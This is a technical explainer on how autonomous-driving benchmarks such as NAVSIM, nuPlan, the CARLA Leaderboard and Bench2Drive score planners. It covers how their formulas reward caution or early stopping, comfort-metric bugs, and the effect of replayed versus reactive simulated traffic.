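Suppose a test starts when the human driver pulls out from behind the van, accelerating at 2 m/s². During the fourth second, the driver covers 7 m in the oncoming lane, so the human's driving-direction score is 0. The filter therefore lets a planner that copies this sensible manoeuvre pass the gate, when it would otherwise score 0 for the whole scene.

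If the test starts earlier, while the human is braking behind the van, the human commits no violation, so the filter does not waive the plan's penalty. The plan to swing out at 8 m/s travels 8 m in the oncoming lane during its fourth second and scores 0. PDMS has no gate for driving direction and can give the same plan a full score, although it leads to the head-on crash described earlier.

The filter applies only when the human driver scores 0. A human who passes the van at a steady 5 m/s gets a driving-direction score of ½, so a planner that does the same loses half its score under Autoware's formula. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that the filter could hide real failures, since human driving is not always a reliable standard for safety.

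### What progress is worth

In all three scores, progress and TTC have the same weight. Failing the TTC check therefore costs as much as making no progress at all. In PDMS, two very different plans tie:

```
No collision risk, no progress:    (5×0 + 5×1 + 2×1) / 12 = 7/12 = 0.58
Full progress, TTC failure:        (5×1 + 5×0 + 2×1) / 12 = 7/12 = 0.58
```

In nuPlan, the cautious drive wins:

```
20% of the human's distance, otherwise perfect:   (5×0.2 + 5 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 0.75
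Full distance, TTC failure:                       (5×1   + 0 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 0.69
```

This order is defensible for a single scene, because a TTC below 0.95 seconds often means a near miss. But a vehicle that covered only a fifth of the distance in every scene would still average a score of 0.75, even though it would be useless to its passengers.

nuPlan's minimum-progress gate limits how far a planner can take this. At 20% of the human's distance the planner scores 0.75, and at 19% it scores 0. NAVSIM has no such gate, but a plan can only make zero progress if the vehicle is at rest or nearly so to begin with. A vehicle travelling at 8 m/s that brakes gently at 2 m/s² stops after four seconds and 16 m. If 32 m was possible, it gets half the progress credit and a PDMS of 0.79, so stopping on an open road for no reason costs 0.21.

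NAVSIM also has a different rule for scenes where the car has little room to move. It compares the distance the plan covers with the distance PDM-Closed covers without colliding or leaving the road. According to Zhu and colleagues, if neither distance is more than 5 m, any plan that passes the gates gets full credit for progress. This is sensible at a red light, where standing still is correct, but a planner can also stand still in traffic moving at 4 km/h and score 1.

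The van scene shows how the gates can strengthen the incentive to wait. In nuPlan, the planner that stops behind the van after 34% of the human's distance scores (5 × 0.34 + 11) / 16 = 0.79 if it does nothing else wrong. A planner that passes the van at 5 m/s, with no other car in sight, scores at most 0.5 because it travels more than 2 m in an oncoming lane within a second. A planner that drives exactly as the human did scores 0, as nuPlan has no filter to excuse violations that the human also committed. But such scenes are uncommon. When Dauner and colleagues replayed the human drives in the Val14 scenarios, the drivers averaged 99 out of 100 for driving direction.

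### nuPlan's finding on conservative driving

Karnchanachari and colleagues break down their baseline planners' scores by scenario type to support their statement that nuPlan's metrics "reward conservative driving". The table shows the scores of the rule-based IDM planner and the imitation planner UrbanDriver on eight of the fourteen types, with non-reactive traffic.

| Scenario type | IDM | UrbanDriver |
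|---|---|---|
| High sideways acceleration | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Driving through a pick-up and drop-off area | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Starting a right turn | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Stopping behind another vehicle | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Stationary in traffic | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Near multiple vehicles | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| High speed | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Changing lane | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All types | 0.73 | 0.68 |

IDM scores higher in nine scenario types, UrbanDriver in three, and they tie in two. IDM does best where the car should stay put or follow the vehicle ahead. UrbanDriver leads most clearly in lane changes, which require more initiative.

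The breakdown is consistent with the statement that caution raises the score, but does not prove it. IDM's largest lead is in scenes with high sideways acceleration, where a planner that follows the lane's centre line is less likely to run off the road. That advantage comes from better steering rather than greater caution. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would need each planner's progress and gate results for each scenario type, but the table gives only total scores. The scoring formula is stronger evidence that caution raises the score. Karnchanachari and colleagues conclude that evaluators need finer measures, specific to each scenario type, to distinguish driving that merely follows the rules from desirable human-like driving.

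### Human drivers who speed

nuPlan's progress score has a distortion in the other direction. It compares the planner's distance with the human's, and the human drivers frequently broke the speed limit. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, a planner that keeps to the limit behind a human who drove at 55 km/h covers at most 91% of the distance. Its CLS is then at most 0.97, however well it drives. Dauner and colleagues call a perfect progress score "practically impossible" for this reason.

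The planner PDM-Hybrid illustrates the trade-off between progress and obeying the speed limit. On Val14 with non-reactive traffic, it scored 100 for keeping to the speed limit and 92 for progress, while the replayed human drives scored 97 and 99. In the weighted average, PDM-Hybrid loses 2.5 points for its missing progress, and the humans lose only 0.75 for speeding. Some of PDM-Hybrid's shortfall may come from waiting longer at junctions, but the average appears to penalize a planner less for matching a speeding human than for falling behind by obeying the limit.

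NAVSIM avoids this problem by measuring progress against PDM-Closed, whose candidate trajectories keep to the speed limit. On this measure, human drivers average 87.5 for progress on the standard test set, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between their PDMS of 94.8 and the maximum of 100. A planner that imitated them perfectly would get the same scores. Neither PDMS nor EPDMS checks the speed limit, so a planner that exceeds it loses no points directly.

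### What one number hides

Most papers print the average of each component beside the total. Putting these averages back into the formula may not reproduce the total, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against it. For TransFuser, an end-to-end planner, the NAVSIM averages are 97.7 for collisions, 92.8 for drivable area, 79.2 for progress, 92.8 for TTC and 100 for comfort. Applying the formula to these averages gives 80.1, but TransFuser's actual PDMS is 84.0.

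Much of the discrepancy arises because PDMS gives no progress credit to a plan that fails a gate. A plan that leaves the road lowers both the drivable-area average and the progress average, so recombining the averages counts the same failure twice. Zhu and colleagues express the progress column as a product:

```
reported progress = share of plans that pass the gates × average progress of those plans
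```

Between 90.5% and 92.8% of TransFuser's plans passed the gates, so those plans made 85% to 88% of the possible progress, about the same as human drivers (87.5%). Most of the apparent gap in progress therefore comes from plans that left the road or hit something. Reported progress can also rise when a planner drives less. After reinforcement learning, the plans of a planner called NoRD became slower and shorter, but its reported progress increased because the share of plans passing the gates rose by about 11 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting progress together with the gates that control it.

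A planner can do better on every component and still have a lower total score. In the non-reactive part of the 2023 nuPlan competition, the team AID beat the team Pegasus on all eight components, including collisions (0.939 against 0.926) and progress (0.841 against 0.793), yet Pegasus scored 0.817 overall and AID 0.809. This is probably because Pegasus's failures fell in the same scenarios. For example, a planner that fails three gates in one scenario out of ten averages 0.9 on each gate and scores zero in one scenario. A planner that fails one gate in one scenario and a different gate in another has higher gate averages (0.9, 0.9 and 1) but scores zero in two scenarios.

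Plotting progress against safety, with one point for each planner, shows differences between planners whose totals are close. The figures below come from Cao and colleagues' leaderboard for NAVSIM v2 in March 2026. The total covers both stages, but the other columns cover only the first. The constant-speed planner averaged 77.5 for progress while staying on the road in only 42.8% of scenes, so the v2 score, unlike PDMS, seems to credit progress even when a plan fails a gate.

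| Planner | EPDMS | Progress | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Extended comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 56.6 | 100 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 36.0 |
| DrivoR | 54.5 | 75.4 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 70.2 |
| SimScale | 53.2 | 69.6 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 28.4 |
| GuideFlow | 51.5 | 79.6 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 58.2 |
| ZTRS | 48.1 | 66.6 | 98.8 | 97.5 | 44.0 |
| LTFv6 | 31.9 | 84.4 | 96.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 |

PDM-Closed scores far higher on progress than the other planners in the table, but lowest on collision avoidance. It has the best total score, yet loses about eleven times as many points to at-fault collisions as SimScale or GuideFlow. Its progress score is 100 because NAVSIM measures progress relative to PDM-Closed. It is also given the map and the true positions of other road users, which the other planners must infer from sensor data.

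ZTRS is to the left of GuideFlow and slightly below it, so in this stage it makes less progress and is no safer. LTFv6 makes more progress than any planner here except PDM-Closed, but it leaves the road in 13% of scenes.

SimScale is the safer planner by its average scores for collisions, drivable area and TTC, which are better than DrivoR's in both stages, but DrivoR has the higher total. DrivoR does better on extended comfort and makes more progress in the first stage. In a scene where both planners pass every gate, the average difference in comfort adds about 0.05 to DrivoR's score and the difference in progress adds about 0.02.

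## Scoring whole routes in CARLA

nuPlan and NAVSIM score at most fifteen seconds of driving at a time. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition that runs in the CARLA simulator, scores whole routes that can be more than 10 km long. Most planners make several mistakes over that distance, so a rule that gave zero for any collision would give nearly all of them zero. CARLA instead removes part of the score for each mistake.

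### Route completion and the infraction penalty

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the Driving Score of a route as a product:

```
Driving Score = R × P
P = p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …
```

R is route completion, the percentage of the route's length that the ego vehicle covers. P is the infraction penalty, which starts at 1. Every infraction of type j multiplies P by a coefficient pⱼ, and nⱼ is the number of such infractions.

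| Infraction | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 |
| Taking over four minutes to get through a blocked situation | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | 0.70 at worst, checked after each quarter of the route |

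Distance driven off the road does not count toward the score. The simulator ends the run early if the vehicle strays more than 30 m from the route or takes no action for 180 seconds.

Suppose a planner drives a 1,000 m route at a normal speed. It runs a red light at 200 m, hits another car at 500 m and gets stuck behind an obstacle at 800 m, where the simulator ends the run. Route completion is 80, the penalty is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the Driving Score is 33.6. If the planner had got past the obstacle and finished the route without another mistake, it would have scored 42.

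The coefficients imply some odd trade-offs. Running two red lights lowers the score slightly more than hitting one pedestrian (a multiplier of 0.49 against 0.50). A planner that stops permanently halfway along the route without an infraction scores 50, the same as one that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian. The same infraction also removes fewer points when others have come before it. On a completed route, the first collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 40 points and the fifth by about 5, regardless of impact speed.

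The overall Driving Score is the mean of the route scores, so, like PDMS, it cannot be calculated from the averages of its parts. In one test, the end-to-end planner TransFuser++ had an average completion of 50.2% and an average penalty of 0.10. Their product is 5.0, but the Driving Score was 1.08, because the planner had the most infractions on the routes where it got furthest.

### Why stopping early pays

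On a long route, each extra kilometre adds to completion but also brings more infractions, which reduce the points already earned. In *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, Zimmerlin (2024) worked out the point beyond which driving farther lowers the score.

Let I be the average factor by which infractions multiply the score per kilometre. For example, a planner that hits one vehicle every two kilometres has I = 0.6^0.5 = 0.77. If infractions are spread evenly along a route of L kilometres, a planner that completes a fraction x of it can expect a score of

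```
DS(x) ≈ 100 · x · I^(xL)
```

The logarithm of this score has its maximum at the same x, and setting its derivative to zero gives

```
1/x + L · ln I = 0
x = −1 / (L · ln I)
```

The best stopping distance, xL, is therefore −1/ln I kilometres, however long the route is. At that point the penalty has fallen to 1/e, or 0.37.

Zimmerlin estimated I at 0.43 for TransFuser++. The official test routes average 10.295 km, so the formula predicts the highest score if the planner stops after a fraction of 0.115 of the route, or about 1.2 km. The predicted score is 4.2 for stopping there and 0.02 for driving the whole route.

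Stopping early raises the score when x is below 1, or equivalently when I < e^(−1/L), which is 0.907 for these routes. A planner whose only infractions are collisions with vehicles falls below this threshold if it has more than one collision every 5.3 km. According to Zimmerlin, none of the leading entries at the time came close to driving well enough to score higher by finishing the route.

The stop is easy to implement. Zimmerlin's team used speed sensor readings to calculate the distance travelled and set the target speed to zero after a fixed distance. The simulator then ended the route for inactivity. For the competition they chose 1.5 km, because the secret test routes seemed to have fewer difficult situations per kilometre than the public ones. Stopping there also avoids the speed check, which first happens a quarter of the way through the route, or at 2.5 km on a 10 km route.

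*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, which Zimmerlin wrote with four colleagues, reports a test on the 20 official validation routes. They ran the same trained network with and without a stop after about one kilometre, three times each:

| TransFuser++ | Route completion | Infraction penalty | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Stops on purpose | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

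The score more than tripled, although the planner drove no better. The score of a version also trained on the test town rose from 0.96 to 5.10. The scores without a stop are higher than the formula predicts for such distances, probably because a few routes with few infractions raise the mean.

The strategy affected the competition too. The best entry on the Leaderboard 2.0 test server in that paper's comparison, CarLLaVA, scored 6.9 and completed 18.1% of the route distance, and the others completed less than 12%. Zimmerlin notes that CarLLaVA's technical report acknowledges the strategy; a low completion rate alone doesn't prove a deliberate stop, since a vehicle may get stuck. CarLLaVA, which won the 2024 challenge, was an early version of the planner in *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Renz and colleagues criticise the Driving Score because, at planners' current level of performance,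 completing more of the route lowers the score.

### Two replacements for the penalty

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* proposes a normalised Driving Score, which replaces the penalty P with the factor per kilometre, I:

```
normalised score = R × I ≈ 100 · x · I
```

Driving further at the same infraction rate no longer lowers the second factor, so the score rises linearly with distance until the end of the route. To keep results in the same range as before, the team multiplied every coefficient by 0.2, which makes the coefficient 0.1 for a pedestrian collision and 0.12 for a vehicle collision. In a run that Zimmerlin reports, stopping after one kilometre raised the ordinary Driving Score from 0.70 to 4.81 but cut the normalised score from 5.02 to 0.98.

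CARLA chose a different remedy. In March 2025 the competition moved to Leaderboard 2.1, with the same routes but a new penalty, because, as CARLA explains, participants had turned to finding the best moment to stop instead of improving their planners. CARLA now adds the infractions up before they reduce the score:

```
P = 1 / (1 + c₁·n₁ + c₂·n₂ + …)
```

The coefficient c is 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. The penalty for a single infraction is about the same as before, such as 0.59 instead of 0.60 for one vehicle collision. The two rules differ more for repeated infractions. Ten vehicle collisions give a penalty of 0.125 under the new rule, compared with 0.006 under the old one. CARLA therefore advises against comparing scores from the two versions.

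If a planner collects s penalty points per kilometre, its expected score under the new rule is 100x / (1 + sxL). The derivative, 100 / (1 + sxL)², is always positive, so driving further always raises the expected score. The table shows the results of all three formulas for a planner that hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometre (I = 0.43) on a 10.295 km route. The normalised score here uses the original coefficients.

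| Distance driven | Leaderboard 2.0 | Leaderboard 2.1 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.2 km | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 3 km | 2.3 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 km | 0.7 | 7.2 | 20.9 |
| 10.295 km | 0.02 | 7.7 | 43.0 |

If infractions are spread evenly along the route, both replacements remove the incentive to stop. Under Leaderboard 2.1, however, completing the second half of the route adds only about half a point to the score.

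The assumption also matters. Suppose a planner drives the first 5 km of a 10 km route without a mistake and would hit one vehicle in each of the remaining kilometres. If it stops halfway, it scores 50 under every formula. If it finishes, it scores 8 under Leaderboard 2.0, 22 under Leaderboard 2.1 and 77 on the normalised score with the original coefficients. With the coefficients scaled by 0.2, the normalised score for finishing is 35. Stopping early can still raise the score under the new official rule when the road ahead is much harder than the road behind. A planner on a secret route cannot plan for this in advance, although it could halt when it predicts a failure. Stopping before a likely crash is arguably good driving, at least if the vehicle later continues.

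Scores on the long routes remain low. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) report a 14% higher Driving Score after adding a collision detector to TransFuser++ in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*. Wizwand's list of published results, *Autonomous Driving on CARLA Town 13 Leaderboard 2.1 (val)*, gives the scores as 4.44 out of 100 without the detector and 5.07 with it. Collisions fell only from 1.65 to 1.61 per kilometre. Koran and colleagues also observe that many timeouts and blocked vehicles result directly from a collision, so one mistake can lower a planner's score several times.

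### Bench2Drive's short routes

Bench2Drive avoids most of these problems by using short routes. It has five routes of about 150 m for each of 44 types of situation, such as a car cutting in or a construction site in the lane. It keeps the multiplied penalties of Leaderboard 2.0, but on a 150 m route the formula favours stopping only for a planner that hits about two vehicles per route. A planner can still gain by stopping before the one hard situation. If the hazard is 100 m along the route, stopping in front of it scores 67, while hitting one vehicle and then finishing scores 60.

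Short routes also produce much higher scores. TransFuser++ scored 84.21 on Bench2Drive's short routes and 0.96 on the long validation routes. Each long route contains around 100 situations, so a planner that handles 95% of them without fault still makes about five mistakes. If all five are collisions with vehicles, the penalty is 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 and the Driving Score is at most 8. Renz and colleagues therefore warn that Bench2Drive and Leaderboard scores are not comparable, although both are called Driving Score.

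The success rate is the share of routes with a perfect score of 100, and it can differ between planners with the same mean Driving Score. A planner that finishes every route but hits one vehicle on each has a mean Driving Score of 60 and a success rate of 0%. One that drives 60% of the routes perfectly and doesn't move on the rest also has a mean Driving Score of 60, but its success rate is 60%. The two measures can also rank real planners differently. In the results collected in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), SparseDriveV2 has a higher Driving Score than DiffRefiner (89.15 against 87.10) but a lower success rate (70.0% against 71.4%).

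Bench2Drive also reports success rates for five abilities, which can reveal weaknesses that an overall score hides: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. TransFuser++ scored 84 overall and succeeded on 82% of the traffic-sign routes, but on only 40% of those that test giving way. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* attributes this partly to the planner's lack of a rear camera, because LiDAR cannot show whether a vehicle approaching from behind is an ambulance.

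### Penalising slow driving

A planner can avoid many collisions by driving very slowly, which the first CARLA Leaderboard did not penalise. According to *PlanT 2.0*, planners drove so slowly that pedestrians no longer affected the result. Leaderboard 2.0 added the speed check, which can multiply the score by 0.7⁴ = 0.24 over a full route, about the same penalty as hitting two pedestrians.

Bench2Drive takes the speed check out of the Driving Score and reports it separately as efficiency. At 20 points along the route, the evaluator calculates the ego vehicle's speed as a percentage of the speed of nearby traffic, then averages the results. A vehicle travelling at 8 m/s among cars at 10 m/s has an efficiency of 80. Most published planners score well above 100, so they drive faster than nearby traffic.

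Some papers nevertheless include the speed penalties in their Bench2Drive scores. Wang and colleagues, who studied whether NAVSIM results predict those on Bench2Drive, collected figures for both protocols:

| Planner | Speed penalties included | Speed reported separately |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 |
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 59.95 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 |

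Hydra-NeXt drives the same way under both protocols but scores eight points higher under the second, because that protocol drops the speed penalties and relaxes the time limit. Its success rate changes much less, from 48.2% to 50.0%. UniAD scores lower than VAD under one protocol and higher under the other. Part of that reversal may come from differences between runs, but readers comparing scores across papers first need to know which protocol each paper used.

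With speed removed, the Driving Score somewhat rewards caution. In a paper on their own planner, CLAP-AD, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues changed only the rule a trained network uses to pick its speed. When the version built on UniAD chose the median of the speeds it classed as safe, its efficiency was 176 and its Driving Score 74.29. When it always chose the fastest, efficiency rose to 253 and the Driving Score fell to 69.53. In the version built on VAD, a similar increase in speed lowered the score by only half a point.

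Planners that barely move get lower Driving Scores because they leave their routes unfinished. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran eight planners and found that those with higher efficiency also tended to have higher Driving Scores (a correlation of 0.85).

### A comfort score for standing still

Bench2Drive's fourth measure, comfort, favours vehicles that barely move. It uses nuPlan's comfort limits. The evaluator divides each route into one-second segments, and the comfort score is the share of segments in which the vehicle stays within every limit throughout.

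In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found several errors in the code. It assumes ten measurements per second although CARLA records twenty, which doubles the computed jerk. It compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, so the rates come out 57 times too high. It also smooths the signals over too short a period, so noise looks like jerky driving. As a result, the vehicle fails almost every segment in which it moves and passes every segment in which it stands still.

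Suppose every moving segment fails the comfort check and every stationary segment passes. A planner that finishes a route in 25 seconds, including two seconds at a stop sign, has a comfort score of 8%. A planner that drives for ten seconds and then stands still for 180 seconds until the simulator ends the run has a comfort score of 95%.

Across the eight planners, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97. VAD and UniAD had the two highest comfort scores. They also spent the most time stationary, over 45% of the total, and had the two lowest Driving Scores.

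The CLAP-AD paper, also from October 2026, compares twenty published methods and finds a correlation of −0.73 between comfort and Driving Score. The most comfortable method, TCP-ctrl, has a Driving Score of only 30.47. The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because strong planners might brake and swerve harder in a test full of emergencies. The measurements of stationary time are stronger evidence because they show directly where the comfort points come from.

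Aghajanzadeh and colleagues have a stake in this finding, because they use it to justify leaving comfort out of their comparison of CLAP-AD with other methods. But the omission doesn't seem to favor their planner, since its two versions rank second and fourth on comfort among the seven methods with a Driving Score above 70.

Correcting the code alone reduces the correlation between comfort and stationary time to 0.66, because a stationary vehicle is still credited with a comfortable segment every second. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues therefore divide each route into 100 stretches of equal length, so that a vehicle scores for comfort only by moving along the route. The correlation then falls to 0.06. VAD drops from first place to fifth, and SparseDriveV2 rises from last to fourth. UniAD remains second despite its low Driving Score. That is reasonable if it drives gently before it gets stuck,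 but it means that comfort is meaningful only alongside a measure of how well the planner completes the route.

With the corrected measure, planners that drive faster give less comfortable rides, as expected. Among planners of similar speed, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found no sign that those with higher Driving Scores give less comfortable rides, although eight planners are too few to rule out a modest effect.

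### Whether the score still separates planners

TFv6, the latest version of TransFuser, has the best Bench2Drive result in the CLAP-AD paper's comparison. In June 2026, the public results list for Bench2Drive, Jia and colleagues' benchmark, put AlignDrive first and did not include TFv6. PDM-Lite, in the first row below, is a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of all road users, and TFv6 learned from its driving. The published figures for PDM-Lite come from *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, and the other published figures come from the CLAP-AD paper. The last column shows the results when Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran the planners.

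| Planner | Driving Score | Success rate | Driving Score when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 97.02 | 92.3% | 96.59 |
| TFv6 | 94.70 | 82.1% | 94.47 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 89.15 | 70.0% | 87.17 |
| AlignDrive | 89.07 | 73.2% | – |
| HiP-AD | 86.77 | 69.1% | – |
| SimLingo | 85.07 | 67.3% | 87.68 |
| UniAD | 45.81 | 16.4% | – |

The score still separates strong planners from weak ones, and TFv6 from the group behind it, but it does not separate the planners within that group. SparseDriveV2 leads SimLingo by four points in the published results but trails it by half a point in the rerun, so a lead of one or two points in the high eighties is weak evidence that a planner is better.

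Among the highest-scoring planners, TFv6 has a Driving Score almost as high as its teacher's. The gap in success rate is wider, with TFv6 failing about 18% of the routes and PDM-Lite about 8%. TFv6 loses roughly 30 points on each route it fails, about the same as the penalty for running one red light. It is weakest at giving way, where it succeeds on 40% of the routes, the same as TransFuser++ two years earlier.

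The lower scores in the table also need careful interpretation. On the ten routes where Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested the controller's steering, a program that ignores all its sensors and follows the route at a constant 5 m/s scored 48.57, less than five points below the original scores of UniAD and VAD.

The ranking also depends on the planners' training data. TFv6 learned from PDM-Lite's driving, while SparseDriveV2, AlignDrive and HiP-AD learned from Bench2Drive's own data, which come from a less consistent expert. Planners may also train in the towns where Bench2Drive tests them. *PlanT 2.0* measures the effect of such overlap on the long validation routes. Its planner, which receives the true positions of other road users, has a normalised score of 28.6, but only 13.4 when its training data exclude the test town.

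Planners still have plenty of room to improve on longer routes. *PlanT 2.0* scores 92.4 on Bench2Drive, less than five points below PDM-Lite, but on the longer validation routes PDM-Lite's normalised score of 61.55 is more than twice that of PlanT 2.0.

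## Choosing how the other road users behave

The behavior of other road users, as well as the planner, affects whether a simulated collision happens. In the scene with the parked van, the same plan led to a head-on crash when the oncoming car replayed its recorded motion, but not when the car could brake. An evaluator can replay the recorded traffic, move vehicles by a hand-written rule, or control them with a neural network trained on human driving.

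### Replayed traffic

Suppose the recorded human driver drove at a constant 10 m/s, with another car following 20 m behind at the same speed. The planner under test instead slows for a pedestrian on the kerb, braking at 1 m/s² to 6 m/s and staying at that speed. The following car repeats its recorded motion.

| Time | Ego speed | Follower's speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 20 m |
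| 2 s | 8 m/s | 10 m/s | 18 m |
| 4 s | 6 m/s | 10 m/s | 12 m |
| 6 s | 6 m/s | 10 m/s | 4 m |
| 7 s | 6 m/s | 10 m/s | 0 m |

A real driver who did not react until the fourth second could still have avoided this crash by braking at 0.7 m/s², which a passenger would barely notice. nuPlan's fault rules don't count the crash against the planner because the impact comes from behind.

Replayed drivers also never make room for the planner. Suppose that in the recording, the human driver signalled at a junction and a driver in a queue moving at 8 m/s slowed to leave a gap. If the planner reaches the junction three seconds later than the human did, the gap has moved 24 m down the road, and nobody opens another. The planner can wait for the queue to end, which reduces its progress, or push in and collide.

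*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) says that replaying recorded traffic makes road users seem far more aggressive than they are, because they cannot leave their recorded paths. In announcing nuPlan, Caesar and colleagues cited earlier work that attributed most failures in closed-loop simulation to traffic that could not react.

The distortion grows as the ego vehicle departs from the recording. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave the ego vehicle a plausible alternative path, such as a different turn, lane or speed, in 2,636 nuPlan scenes. At least one replayed vehicle collided with the ego vehicle in 83% of scenes. They chose the paths to conflict with the recorded traffic, so the figure for ordinary tests would be much lower.

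### The Intelligent Driver Model

In nuPlan's reactive mode, vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). At each step, the simulator finds the nearest vehicle ahead in the same lane, measures the gap s and the closing speed Δv, and computes the gap the driver would want:

```
s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))
```

Here v is the vehicle's speed, s₀ the gap it keeps at a standstill and T its desired headway. The last term widens the desired gap when the vehicle is closing in. The acceleration is then

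```
acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²)
```

The first part of the bracket pushes the vehicle towards its desired speed v₀, usually the speed limit. The last part makes it brake when the actual gap is smaller than the desired one. The simulator updates the speed and moves the vehicle along the centre line of its lane.

Dauner and colleagues list the settings for nuPlan's IDM planner as s₀ = 1 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 3 m/s². With these values and a desired speed of 15 m/s, a car travelling at 10 m/s behaves as follows:

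| Situation ahead | Desired gap | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | – | +0.8 m/s² |
| Ego vehicle at 10 m/s, 20 m away | 16 m | +0.2 m/s² |
| Ego vehicle at 6 m/s, 20 m away | 27.5 m | −1.1 m/s² |
| Ego vehicle pulls in at 6 m/s, 6 m away | 27.5 m | −20.3 m/s² |

In the third row, the car brakes gently, as the replayed follower should have done. The last row shows how yielding traffic can hide an unsafe merge. The car matches the ego vehicle's speed in about half a second and stays more than 5 m behind, but only by braking about twice as hard as good tyres allow on a dry road. This can happen because the formula uses b, which Dauner and colleagues call the maximum deceleration, only to set the desired gap and does not limit braking to b.

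The run therefore contains no collision, and once the ego vehicle is in the lane, nuPlan's time-to-collision check ignores the car behind it. A human driver who took one second to react would have had 2 m left when starting to brake and needed to brake at 4 m/s², while one who took 1.5 seconds would have hit the ego vehicle.

IDM traffic can also be less cooperative than real drivers. Each vehicle responds only to what is ahead in its own lane, so it does not react to a car that signals and edges across from the next lane, and it never steers round anything. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) shows a junction where an IDM vehicle keeps to its centre line and cuts into the ego vehicle's path, although a human driver would have moved over slightly.

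Pedestrians still replay their recorded motion, so if the planner brings the car to a crosswalk two seconds earlier than the human driver did, a pedestrian may walk into the side of the car.

### How scores change when traffic reacts

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) tested planners on the Val14 scenarios with both kinds of traffic. The planners included Diffusion Planner and PlanTF, which were trained by imitation learning, and CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning.

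| Driver | Score, replayed traffic | Score, IDM traffic | Progress, replayed | Progress, IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 90.3 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 | 94.4 | 91.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.6 | 82.7 | 94.2 | 85.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.6 | 76.1 | 90.7 | 77.2 |
| Recorded human drive | 93.5 | 80.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Diffusion Planner loses about seven points. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) repeated the test with five random seeds and found almost the same drop, from 89.87 to 82.38. Jaeger and colleagues attribute such losses to imitation planners being trained on recorded traffic, so that they struggle when vehicles behave differently. Slow IDM traffic may also delay planners, but PDM-Closed loses less than two points of progress in the same scenes.

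The human drive loses 13 points because it is a replay and cannot react when the IDM cars behave differently from the recorded ones. If an IDM car pulls away from a traffic light more slowly than the real car did, the replayed human runs into it. The human's sub-score for avoiding at-fault collisions falls from 98.8 to 85.6, but this drop is not a measure of how well the human drove.

Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that IDM traffic may give their IDM planner an "unfair advantage", because both make the same assumptions about how vehicles behave. In their baseline tests, the planner scored 0.03 higher with IDM traffic than with replayed traffic, while UrbanDriver scored 0.01 lower. But a planner that drives straight ahead at constant speed gained 0.05. The IDM planner's gain may therefore come from traffic that reacts to avoid collisions, which would help any planner that doesn't avoid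 them itself.

### Traffic controlled by a neural network

*nuPlan-R*, from November 2025, replaces IDM with a network trained on recorded driving. The simulator rates every vehicle by its distance, relative speed and heading relative to the ego vehicle. The network controls the vehicles with the highest ratings, and the others replay the recording. Peng and colleagues compared eight planners on two sets of nuPlan scenarios, one random and one difficult. Six of them are in this table:

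| Planner | Random, IDM | Random, nuPlan-R | Hard, IDM | Hard, nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| IDM | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| UrbanDriver | 60.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 55.7 |

The ranking of all eight planners stays the same on the random scenarios, but Diffusion Planner and PlanTF overtake both PDM planners on the hard ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from simplistic traffic and that their benchmark is fairer to learned planners.

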